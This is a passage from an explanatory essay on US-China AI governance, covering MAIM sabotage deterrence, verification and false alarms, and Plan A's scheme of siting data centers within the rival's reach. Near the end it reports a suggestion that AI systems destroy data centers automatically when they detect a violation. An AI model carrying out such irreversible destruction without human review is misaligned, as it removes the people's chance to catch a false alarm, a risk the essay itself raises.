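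Suppose also that being overtaken would do the government 100 units of harm, while an attack would do it 20 and certainly prevent it from being overtaken. Waiting then does 30 units of harm on average, so the government attacks, even though there is a 70% chance that the alarm is false. The rival can make the same calculation, and if it expects an attack whether or not it is breaking out, it has a reason to strike first.

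Inspections could make this much safer. If they reduced the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, an alarm would be correct about 81% of the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the rivals to communicate, verify each other's activities, and have ways to distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers. But according to AI Frontiers, governments probably would not make this distinction accurately and quickly enough.

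MAIM therefore depends on good verification but gives each country a reason to refuse it. An attacker could use the chip inventory prepared for inspectors to choose targets. Iran raised a similar concern after the strikes on its nuclear sites. A government that took the threat seriously might also spread its chips across many small buildings, which would make its declarations harder to check.

### New chips within the rival's reach

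Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a US-Chinese slowdown, is meant to give both countries the power to stop each other without a war. It would let the number of chips keep growing during the slowdown. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates from the plan's figures that the world's compute would increase about a hundredfold by 2033. If the deal then collapsed and the countries resumed racing, an intelligence explosion would happen about 25 times faster than without the added chips.

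To prevent this, the United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each country could attack the other's data centers, and the owner would probably destroy its chips before abandoning them. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, argues that if the sites were farther from the rival, the owner might try to defend them, which could lead to a larger war, or the rival might not bother to attack. Afterward, both countries would fall back on an agreed reserve of chips, roughly in proportion to what each had before the deal.

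Kokotajlo's team also proposes a technical version, in which new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep running and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. This would be less violent, but either government might suspect that the other had found a way around it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo recommends using both methods.

Mutual exposure would give a weaker country a power it now lacks, because the stronger one would have agreed to it. It would work less well against chips made before the deal, since many of those would stay in the reserve. It would also do nothing about a rival that refuses to sign.

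### Would either country use the power?

A country that destroyed a rival's data centers would probably lose its own. Forethought argues that this reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Fear of retaliation normally discourages a country from attacking, but here it could discourage a country from punishing a violation. In the sabotage example, the government attacks if it thinks the chance of a breakout is above 20%. If it also expected to lose data centers worth 30, its total loss from attacking would be 50, and it would attack only if the chance was above 50%. It would no longer attack over an alarm with a 30% chance of being correct, which would prevent many mistaken attacks but also let some real breakouts continue.

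Kokotajlo wants destroying data centers to be costly, so that governments don't do it over an ordinary dispute, such as a tariff. But he accepts that a country might defy the threat, expecting the others not to carry it out. For example, a future American president might argue plausibly that superintelligence was now safe. Other governments might doubt it but be unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger they considered unlikely. The threat would also become less credible over time, because the cost of carrying it out would rise as economies came to depend more on AI.

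The threat would be weaker coming from China than from the United States. According to Forethought, Plan A projects that by 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's compute and China 20%. If both lost their exposed data centers and fell back on their reserves, the split would be 80% to 8%. China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth, giving it a strong reason not to respond to an American violation. A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* imagines the opposite case, in which China's economy depends less on AI chips than America's and Beijing uses the arrangement for economic advantage. In both cases, a country's willingness to respond would depend on what it could lose as well as on what inspectors had found.

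The same critic points out that nothing would mark the start of an AI breakout as clearly as radar shows a missile launch. Experts would probably disagree about whether a new training method was dangerous, and under the plan governments could settle such disputes only by bargaining. In a reply below the critique, someone from the plan's side says they would welcome a better procedure, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present situation. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically if they detected a violation. This would deal with a government's hesitation but also remove the last chance for people to notice a false alarm.

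The host countries would have their own interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations. Kokotajlo replies that other countries could replace them, and that many would want the money and influence. A host could also destroy or seize the chips itself, so the two rivals would have to trust it as well.

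Friedman's broader objection is that verification can't make a bargain attractive to a side that dislikes how it divides the benefits. Plan A would give China time to catch up and access to American research, which are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. The stronger party would have to choose to make itself vulnerable, and it usually has the least reason to. Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives such a slowdown about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously deteriorating within ten years.

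Friedman would start with smaller exchanges, such as limited access to declared civilian data centers in return for looser export controls. If China then closed a site to inspectors, the United States could tighten the controls again, and if the United States broke the agreement, China could withdraw access. Neither response would stop the other country from training a model, but each government could carry out its response without destroying anything.
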